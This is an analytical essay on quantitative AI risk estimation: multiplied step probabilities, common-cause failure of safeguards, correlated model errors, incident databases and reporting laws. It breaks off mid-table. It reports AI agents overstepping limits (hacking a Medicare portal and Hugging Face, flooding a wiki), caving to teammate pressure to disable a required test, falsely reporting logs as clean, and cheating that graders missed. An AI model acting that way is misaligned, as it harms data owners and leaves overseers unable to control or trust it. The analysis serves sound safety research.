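In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, estimated that small criminal gangs without AI cause about $102 million of damage a year through one type of attack on medium-sized firms. It reached this figure by splitting the attack into parts, estimating each part and multiplying the results. A network security expert may have seen a particular step succeed or fail many times, whereas forecasters who estimate the risk of a whole catastrophe have no comparable experience. But multiplying adds assumptions, especially about whether the steps, or the safeguards against them, tend to fail together.

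### A ransomware model, from inputs to result

In the attack, criminals break into a firm's network, copy and lock its files, and demand a ransom. It is one of nine scenarios that Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The expected loss per year is

$$L = N \times A \times p \times D$$

where N is the number of gangs, A the attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. The inputs are 10 gangs, 200 attempts, 6.4% and $0.8 million.

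None of these numbers is a direct measurement. To estimate the number of gangs, the analysts started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers and multiplied by the shares they thought fitted the scenario. They considered anything from 1 to 40 gangs plausible. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400. The analysts chose 200 because they gave the first method more weight.

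The chance of success is itself a product. The attackers have to complete nine uncertain steps, and the analysts gave each a probability between 50% and 90%:

$$0.6\times0.5\times0.7\times0.85\times0.65\times0.9\times0.9\times0.85\times0.8\approx0.064$$

Small errors in the same direction compound quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If the true probability of every step were 10% higher (0.66 instead of 0.6, for example), the chance of success would be 15%. It would range from 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of the analysts' range to 43% if every step were at the top.

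They did check the total against outside data. The model implies that 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned as much per person, victims would pay about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. The figure of 3,000 is a guess too, but the comparison makes it less likely that the baseline is wrong by a factor of 100.

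To account for AI, the analysts used two sets of hacking tasks that developers already use to test their AI systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Experts are told the hardest task a hypothetical AI system can do, then estimate how likely each step would be to succeed with its help. Nine cybersecurity experts each made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, SaferAI had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds.

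A computer then drew values for every input thousands of times and multiplied them each time. With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year and a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI system that could do every task in both sets, the most likely loss was $196 million.

The $103 million estimate with AI isn't comparable to the $102 million estimate without it. The $102 million is the product of the most likely value of each input, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The human experts also expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

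### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the steps does not in itself require them to be independent. For steps s₁, s₂ and so on, it is always true that

$$P(\text{all succeed})=P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\,P(s_3\mid s_1,s_2)\cdots$$

The experts have to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. SaferAI explicitly asks them to do this, as it did for a simpler scenario in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

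The answer can be badly wrong if experts give the overall probability of each step rather than its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has nine steps. Half of all firms are careless, and each step works against them 90% of the time. The other half are careful, and each step works against them 30% of the time. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying nine of those gives 1%. The true chance of a successful attack is 19%, almost all of it from the careless firms. An attacker who has completed one step is probably inside a careless firm, so the next step has a 75% chance of working, not 60%. Few experts are likely to make that adjustment correctly for every later step.

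The model also assumes independence when it multiplies the number of gangs by their chance of success. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks should attract more criminals and that they leave this out. Suppose attacks are equally likely to be easy or hard, and that easy attacks attract 18 gangs with an 11% chance of success, while hard ones attract 2 gangs with a 1.8% chance. The averages are 10 gangs and 6.4%, as in SaferAI's model, but the expected number of successes is 58% higher than the product of those averages.

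The model also leaves out any route to success that nobody thought of, which makes its estimate too low. It assumes criminals have full use of the AI system, as if the developer's safeguards never worked, and leaves out improvements in defence, both of which make the estimate too high.

The analysts pay little attention to the tail. Experts give a range for the average damage per attack, and the analysts fit a distribution with a fixed upper limit to that range. The damage from single attacks could vary far more than this average. If a few huge losses make up much of the total, as with the oil company's insurance claims, an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks will underestimate the average. Both SaferAI papers acknowledge this problem and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

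### Three safeguards and one shared cause

Dependence matters most when analysts multiply small probabilities. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case one time in a million. Now suppose half of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as a kind of request that none of their designers considered. That cause alone makes all three miss 0.5% of dangerous cases, or 1 in 200.

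For n safeguards that each miss a fraction q of cases, with a share β of those misses due to the common cause, the chance that all of them miss is

$$P(\text{all miss})=\beta q+\big[(1-\beta)q\big]^n$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
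| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Even if only 1% of misses have a common cause, the third safeguard adds much less protection than it seems to, and the fourth adds almost none. Similarly, adding more loans to the mortgage pools could not protect them from a bad year in the housing market, because the loans shared that risk.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure, and have estimated it for decades because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes their simplest method, which uses the same β. The method assumes that every part in the group fails when the common cause occurs, and the analyst neglects the chance that several parts fail independently. That chance is the second term in the formula, which the table shows is usually tiny.

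Analysts estimate β from records of past failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search reports from commercial reactors for events in which one cause disabled several parts, and enter them in a database that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses to estimate such figures. If 50 out of 1,000 pump failures came from causes that disabled the whole group, β would be 5%. A single plant has too few failures to estimate β, so analysts take the share from the whole industry and apply it to the plant's own failure rate. More detailed methods distinguish causes that disable two parts from those that disable three or more. Analysts group parts that have something in common, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a damp room.

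AI safeguards don't have decades of failure reports. But unlike an engineer testing reactor pumps, a developer can run two AI systems on the same 10,000 questions in an afternoon and count how often both fail on the same question.

### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

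Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This makes it less useful for a developer to have one good model check another, because as models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the checker would make too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

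The 60% can't be used directly in the safeguard formula, though, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the formula requires the rate at which both are wrong. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

A test of 15 models on Colombian law is more relevant to safety calculations. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%, or about 1 in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only about 1 in 33,000. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

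*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of three companies' models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people. At 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The range for people comes from a different study, and part of the correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who always say 50% make identical errors. Still, the result is a reason for caution about SaferAI's five simulated experts, which were all the same language model. Murray and colleagues found that these simulated experts differed from one another less than the human experts did.

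All of these tests use questions with known answers, on which models fail fairly often, so we can't infer from them how often two safeguards would miss the same rare, dangerous case. The results still make independence a poor default assumption.

### Agents that check less in teams

A risk model can also go wrong because a safeguard works less well when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others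 running on the same model.

The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients. The share of cases they caught was 59 percentage points lower with the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points lower with two others, and 1 to 5 points lower with the remaining two.

Team members mostly kept to their own piece of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Those three behaviours explained 84% of the difference, which shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for them.

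That figure needs some caution because it comes from a statistical comparison of runs, and the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models, all of which came from Anthropic.

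Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. It worked better to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Safeguards can become less reliable when combined, even without a shared cause of failure. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of problems when working alone but 10% when they know others are checking. If their misses are independent, together they will miss 1 in 1,000 problems instead of 1 in a million. An analyst who measures each safeguard separately cannot detect this.

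Bigger teams can also pressure an agent to approve a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a teammate asked a model to approve switching off a required software test. The model agreed in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request. But not every model has trouble with large teams. When models had to check the work logs of sixteen teammates for misconduct, one wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs, while two others read every log every time.

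### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries set limits that a calculated risk must not exceed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

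AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. They decide in advance that if a model can do some dangerous task, they will add particular protections. This avoids estimating a probability, but it means nobody has calculated how much risk remains once the protections are in place. Murray and colleagues cite the aviation limit as an example of what numerical risk estimates make possible.

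A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If they overlook a cause that makes several parts fail together, the result could be wrong by a factor of thousands. An AI developer trying to show compliance with a similar limit would face the same problem with far less data.

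*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that limits on acceptable risk would still be useful. A company that has to set its limit beforehand can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and regulators could hold different dangers to the same standard. But a limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as it did for the bankers who adjusted mortgage CDOs until they passed the rating agency's model. Because AI risks are hard to estimate, the paper recommends that for now these limits inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not determine either.

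SaferAI's results support that advice. Suppose a regulator capped losses from the ransomware scenario at $500 million a year. The most likely loss with 2025's AI is $103 million, well below the cap, but the top of the 90% range is three and a half times the cap. Whether the AI system passed would depend on which figure the regulator used.

### The case for writing the numbers down

SaferAI argues that such models are useful even if their numbers are wrong. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove, but if a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, its makers have to find the faulty input. Two experts who disagree about the total can also compare their estimates step by step, and may find that they differ on only one step.

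There is a little evidence that an expert reviewer can find errors in the individual probabilities of such a model. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of a model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved one reviewer and one model, but a reviewer given a single overall estimate could have objected only to the total.

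The defence is weaker for assumptions that never appear as numbers. A reviewer who reads that a step has a 60% chance of success can say it should be 40%. Modellers usually assume independence by leaving out any dependence between steps, and reviewers are less likely to notice an omission than a wrong number. The rating agencies at least wrote down the correlation they assumed between mortgage securities, so specialists at one agency could test it.

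Analysts can state dependence as explicitly as the other inputs. In SaferAI's method, they can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that changes the probability of several steps at once. If they suspect dependence but can't identify the cause, they can link the steps with a copula, as in the mortgage models, although SaferAI kept its cyber models simpler. For a set of safeguards, the nuclear engineers' β would be enough. Nobody knows its true value for AI, but a developer who claims that three safeguards will fail together only once in a million cases would have to state that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the safeguards' misses have a common cause, and justify that figure.

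## What evidence could expose a wrong estimate before a disaster

In all six historical cases, there was evidence against the estimate before a disaster or a later study exposed the error. The table shows what that evidence was and why it had little effect.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Evidence available earlier | Who had it | Why it had little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draupner wave, 1995 | Crests rise no further than troughs fall | Second-order wave theory and earlier records of rogue waves | Oceanographers and offshore engineers | Offshore engineers did use it, but many ship designers still assumed a simple sine wave |
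| Vargas rainstorm, 1999 | Extreme rainfall has a thin tail | Century-long rain records elsewhere, and the storm of 1951 | Operators of rain gauges in Venezuela and abroad | Institutions recommended the Gumbel distribution, and short records rarely contradicted it |
| Ahr flood, 2021 | Seventy years of measurements represent the largest floods | Flood marks from 1804 and 1910 | Residents, and researchers who published the flows in 2014 | Converting marks into flows took a lot of work, and the mapping rules did not explicitly require it |
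| Fund losses, August 2007 | Returns are normal with a steady standard deviation, and other funds' positions don't matter | Heavy tails in cotton prices, and the funds' overlapping positions | Economists had the prices, but each fund knew only its own positions | The normal distribution was convenient, and funds kept their positions secret |
| Mortgage securities, 2004 to 2008 | Defaults on similar securities have a correlation of 0.3 | A simulation that gave about 0.8 | A few specialists at one rating agency | They thought their method was simplistic and the task was not theirs |
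| Yucca Mountain, 1998 | Differences between places are chance variation at one place, and rock can transmit any shaking | Balanced rocks and undamaged cavities | Geologists who could inspect the site | The 1998 study did not test its curve against them |

The Draupner wave fits the pattern least well, because the platform's engineers had used the better theory and the crest stayed below their 10,000-year height. Anyone willing to do the work could have collected the evidence for Vargas and the Ahr. Rain and rivers don't react to forecasts, so old records were still mostly useful. In August 2007, no single manager could have seen the whole danger. At the rating agency, a few specialists had a much better figure but no reason to report it. At Yucca Mountain, the absence of damage showed that the risk was lower than estimated.

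AI is closer to the financial cases than to the floods because developers hold most of the relevant records, publishing them can embarrass a company, and the systems change every few months.

### Ten years without a catastrophe

The simplest evidence about a catastrophe is that it hasn't happened. Suppose AI has the same chance p of causing one every year, and the years are independent, as in the survival formula for the balanced rocks. The chance of ten quiet years is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches

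$$p = 1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

Ten quiet years therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 26%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest annual risk still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This doesn't make 26% a likely value. How far a quiet decade should change someone's mind depends on how probable it was under different estimates. With an annual risk of 20%, ten quiet years had only an 11% chance, so they count heavily against that estimate. They had a 90% chance with an annual risk of 1%, and a 99.9% chance with 0.01%. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 0.01% equally likely should still give the 1% estimate a probability of about 47%.

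Forecasters disagree mostly about risks of this smaller kind. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%. If none happens by 2030, the odds favoring the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' should rise by about 0.3%, which is too little to notice.

The calculation also assumes a process that doesn't change, but AI systems of 2016 are a poor guide to those of 2026. A quiet decade gives an upper limit only for the average risk from the systems people used during it. If only the last two years are relevant, the limit rises from 26% to 78%.

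### Smaller events as evidence about the tail

Moderately extreme events are more informative than the most extreme ones because there are more of them. An analyst can fix a threshold in advance, use the model to calculate the expected number of events above it, and compare that number with the actual count.

For the invented rain gauge, with location 50 and scale 20, the Gumbel model predicts an average of 0.44 days above 140 mm in 40 years, and the model with a shape of 0.2 predicts 1.6. Three such days in that period would be good evidence against a thin tail, because the chance of three or more is about 1% under the Gumbel model and 22% under the heavy-tailed one. That evidence could arrive long before the 400 mm day that causes the disaster. But the threshold has to be high enough for the models' predictions to differ. The Basel backtest used a loss level that banks should expect to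 exceed two or three times a year, where a thin and a heavy tail look much alike.

A second check uses the size of the excesses as well as their number. The mean excess is the average amount by which values above a threshold u exceed it. In the tail of a GEV with a shape below 1, it is

$$e(u)=E[X-u \mid X>u]=\frac{\sigma+\xi(u-\mu)}{1-\xi}$$

The analyst plots this average against the threshold. The line is flat for an exponential tail, because values above 100 mm exceed 100 mm by the same average amount as values above 60 mm exceed 60 mm. The line rises for a heavy tail and falls for a tail with an upper limit.

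| Threshold (mm) | Mean excess, shape 0 (mm) | Mean excess, shape 0.2 (mm) | Days above it in 40 years, shape 0 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 27.5 | 24 and 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 37.5 | 3.3 and 5.3 |
| 140 | 20 | 47.5 | 0.4 and 1.6 |

One gauge rarely provides enough data for this. With a shape of 0.2, the mean excess rises by 10 mm between the first two thresholds, but the mean excess above 100 mm is based on about five days and has a standard error of roughly 21 mm. With 100 independent gauges, the standard error falls to about 2 mm and the slope becomes obvious. Koutsoyiannis pooled 169 long records for much the same reason.

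If the shape is 1 or more, the theoretical mean is infinite and the plot never settles. Analysts then work with logarithms. For n events with sizes x₁ to xₙ above a threshold u, they estimate the exponent a of a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −a, by

$$\hat a=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(x_i/u)}$$

The standard error of the estimated tail exponent is about the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, so with 100 events it is roughly 10% of the exponent. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) applies this approach to power cuts, and estimates the tail only from events above a size threshold, where the data form a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

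All of these checks fail if the largest events have a different cause from the smaller ones. On the Ahr, records of a thousand more winter peaks would have added almost no information about summer floods. Tests of language models have the same weakness when they leave out the most dangerous kind of prompt. The remedy is to sort events by cause before plotting them and to look for small events with the suspected cause, though there will be none to find if that cause produces only large ones. The 1910 flood had only about half the flow of the 2021 flood, but it was a better warning than any number of winter floods because it also happened in summer.

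### What AI incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, which are the obvious place to look for moderate extremes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three commonly cited collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and AIAAIC. Each has its own definition of an incident. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, mostly from the news.

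Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a database. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, month by month from 2019. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The database contained no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

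The comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the database's incidents happened outside California or involved Teslas under human supervision. News coverage is also probably more complete for deaths than for minor collisions, and deaths matter more for the tail. But uneven coverage distorts the tail. Suppose accidents with ten deaths are a tenth as common as accidents with one, and journalists report every ten-death accident but only a tenth of the one-death accidents. The database will then contain equal numbers of each, and the tail will look far heavier than it is.

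Estimating risk from a count of incidents also requires a denominator, such as the number of uses. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that raw counts combine how often harm occurs per use, how much people use AI, and how readily people report harm. They tried to separate these factors for chatbot conversations with Americans who were thinking about suicide or self-harm. They classed a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

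Mengesha and colleagues used figures published by OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use to calculate that there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total conversations on the subject grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. The calculation assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for rough uncertainties, the researchers put the probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew at only 59%. Even so, an analyst using only the database would have underestimated the scale of the problem by a factor of several hundred thousand, and would probably have got the trend in risk per conversation wrong.

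Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones.

### Measuring severity

To fit a tail, an analyst needs to know how severe incidents are as well as how many there are. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates incidents for ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and separates direct, indirect and inferred harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 of these ratings, which implies about 1,500 incidents. The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The mean excess and the power-law formula above are therefore not meaningful for these ratings.

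Official thresholds for the worst outcomes don't help much, because they define those outcomes differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. If databases recorded deaths and financial losses, analysts could apply whichever threshold they wanted.

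Researchers have fitted a few distributions anyway. *RiskNet* (2026) groups news reports into about 54,000 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law. This distribution describes how much journalists cover each incident, and they can cover a harmless failure heavily because it is funny.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of errors made by 21 language models and finds that for 17 of them, severe errors become rarer more slowly than an exponential curve would predict. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21. The severity scale has only eight levels above zero, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can establish a heavy tail on a scale with a maximum. The heaviness of the tail also depends on how much harm each level represents. Earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic, so if the frequency of earthquakes falls exponentially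 with magnitude, it follows a power law in energy. If each level of an error scale stands for ten times as much harm as the level below, a thin tail in the grades could likewise hide a heavy tail in the harm.

Hydrologists can use extremes from similar rivers, as they did in the envelope curves for the Ahr. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be cyberattacks. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits a power law to the size of cyber events, measured by a weighted count of victims, and finds that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. A statistical test did not reject the power law. The exponent is about 0.74, which makes the theoretical average size infinite.

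The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance to the smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If AI disasters with at least 50 deaths were that likely and became rarer with size at the same rate as cyber events, the chance of one killing a tenth of humanity by then would be about 1 in 200,000. The panel gave 1% to 5%. The cyber slope is based on victims rather than deaths, so this is only an illustration, but a small error in the exponent could not explain so large a gap. Either the catastrophe forecasts are far too high, or the experts have a separate kind of event in mind.

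### Near misses at OpenAI

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

The best-documented delay concerns a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from e-mails and messages released in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company e-mailed a public inbox for security tips at the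 government agency responsible. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the e-mail.

Delays like this make the recent past look safer than it was. A count of known incidents in July would have missed this one, and in the study of self-driving cars the average reporting delay was 170 days. Better detection can have the opposite effect. In an incident report that Forlini quotes, OpenAI states that its monitoring now covers all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), so it may find more incidents even if its agents misbehave less.

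The 19 cases are also a selected sample. In September, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, then announced a voluntary reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The public record therefore depends partly on what one company chooses to publish, so there is no reason to treat 19 as a rate.

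The 19 cases may not be independent either. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that automated graders rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders failed to notice. If one fault in training caused many of the cases, they provide less evidence than 19 independent cases would.

Turning near misses into a risk estimate requires a guess about the tail, namely how likely each near miss is to become a disaster. If 20 near misses occur each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the annual risk is about 2%. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.02%, and counting near misses more carefully would not narrow that range.

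Incidents are more useful for showing which safeguards fail together. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag this, and marked some responses correct. If a developer logged the result of every safeguard in every incident, it could begin to estimate β, the share of misses with a common cause. The estimate would probably be too low, since incidents that every safeguard missed are the least likely to appear in the log.

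People can also draw false comfort from a near miss. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records in the Medicare breach. That is evidence of safety if a barrier stopped the agent, but not if the agent simply had no use for those records, because the next agent may have a use for them.

### Who has to report what

Mandatory reports could remove some of this selection. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission listed early detection of risks among the requirement's aims and issued draft guidance with a reporting template. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main obligations for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Article 73 will probably produce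 few reports before then.

Article 55 of the Act separately covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers report to the EU's AI Office. Providers that have signed the accompanying code of practice accept fixed reporting deadlines. For example, they must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

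It is less clear which incidents companies must report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

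California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to a handful of developers. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the incidents they must report: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if the harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which they can do confidentially, according to the law firm Sidley.

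This design suits an authority that has to respond to emergencies, but it reveals little about the tail. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably have fallen outside those three categories. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. Mengesha and colleagues add that California does not require public disclosure and no EU body has to combine or publish the reports. As of May 2026, the only other AI-specific reporting duty they found was in a New York law that starts in 2027.

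Australia may go further. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that calls on it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. Accepting this recommendation commits the government only to considering a reporting requirement. The government also plans a dedicated regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

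California's older rules for self-driving cars come closer to what an analyst needs, because they require companies to report every collision, however small, and the miles driven. The equivalent for AI agents would be to report every unauthorised action above some modest threshold, along with the number of tasks the agents carried out. Developers would also have to keep their logs. The signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

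### Can survivors learn from survival?

Some researchers think that even a long record without an extinction catastrophe is no evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so any observer will find a past without one, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this the anthropic shadow in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks. The first safety analysis of the American collider overlooked a bias of this type.

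Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, reply that our survival is evidence about the risk. Humanity was far more likely to survive a decade with an annual extinction risk of 0.01% than with one of 20%, so its survival favours the lower figure. In the same way, a patient who wakes up after an operation has some reason to think it was safe, even though she could not have concluded anything if she had died.

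The critics seem to have the better argument, but it depends on treating one's own existence as something that might not have happened, and philosophers disagree about that. The dispute matters little in practice for AI, because ten years without a disaster are weak evidence against a small risk whoever is right, and most people would survive to record a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

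### Observations that should change an estimate

Before they see the data, analysts should choose which observations would show that an estimate is wrong. At Maiquetía, two defensible thresholds gave return periods of 600 years and 30 million years. After a disaster, analysts can easily favor the threshold that makes it look foreseeable.

A risk estimate should also equal the average of the estimates that new evidence could lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of happening this year and would raise the estimate from 1% to 3%. A year without the incident should then lower the estimate to about 0.8%. If someone can imagine evidence that would raise their estimate but none that would lower it, the estimate is probably already wrong.

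These observations should raise an estimate:

| Observation | Data needed | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more harms of a size that the model expected at most 0.5 times in the period | Deaths and losses from every harm above a fixed size | The Ahr, where the floods of 1804 and 1910 contradicted the gauge's curve |
| Harms become rarer with size more slowly than the model assumes, by over two standard errors | At least 100 measured harms above a threshold, sorted by cause | Vargas, where long records from elsewhere showed a heavier tail |
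| Safeguards miss the same dangerous case more often than the model assumes | The result of every safeguard in every test and incident | Mortgage securities, where a simulation gave a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.3 |
| A serious incident has a cause that appears in none of the model's scenarios | Published investigations of causes, including those of near misses | The Ahr, where the largest floods came in summer and most of the data came from winter |
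| Agents from several developers misbehave at the same time for the same reason | Dated incidents from all developers, and a list of the models and tools they share | August 2007, when funds with the same positions sold together |
| A search of old logs finds serious incidents that routine monitoring missed | Regular searches, some of them by outsiders | The weather ships' wave recorders, which could not register waves above their limit |

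Support for lowering an estimate is thinner, because only Yucca Mountain was an overestimate. A run of quiet years is missing from this second table because it helps only when the model expected several events:

| Observation | Data needed | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|
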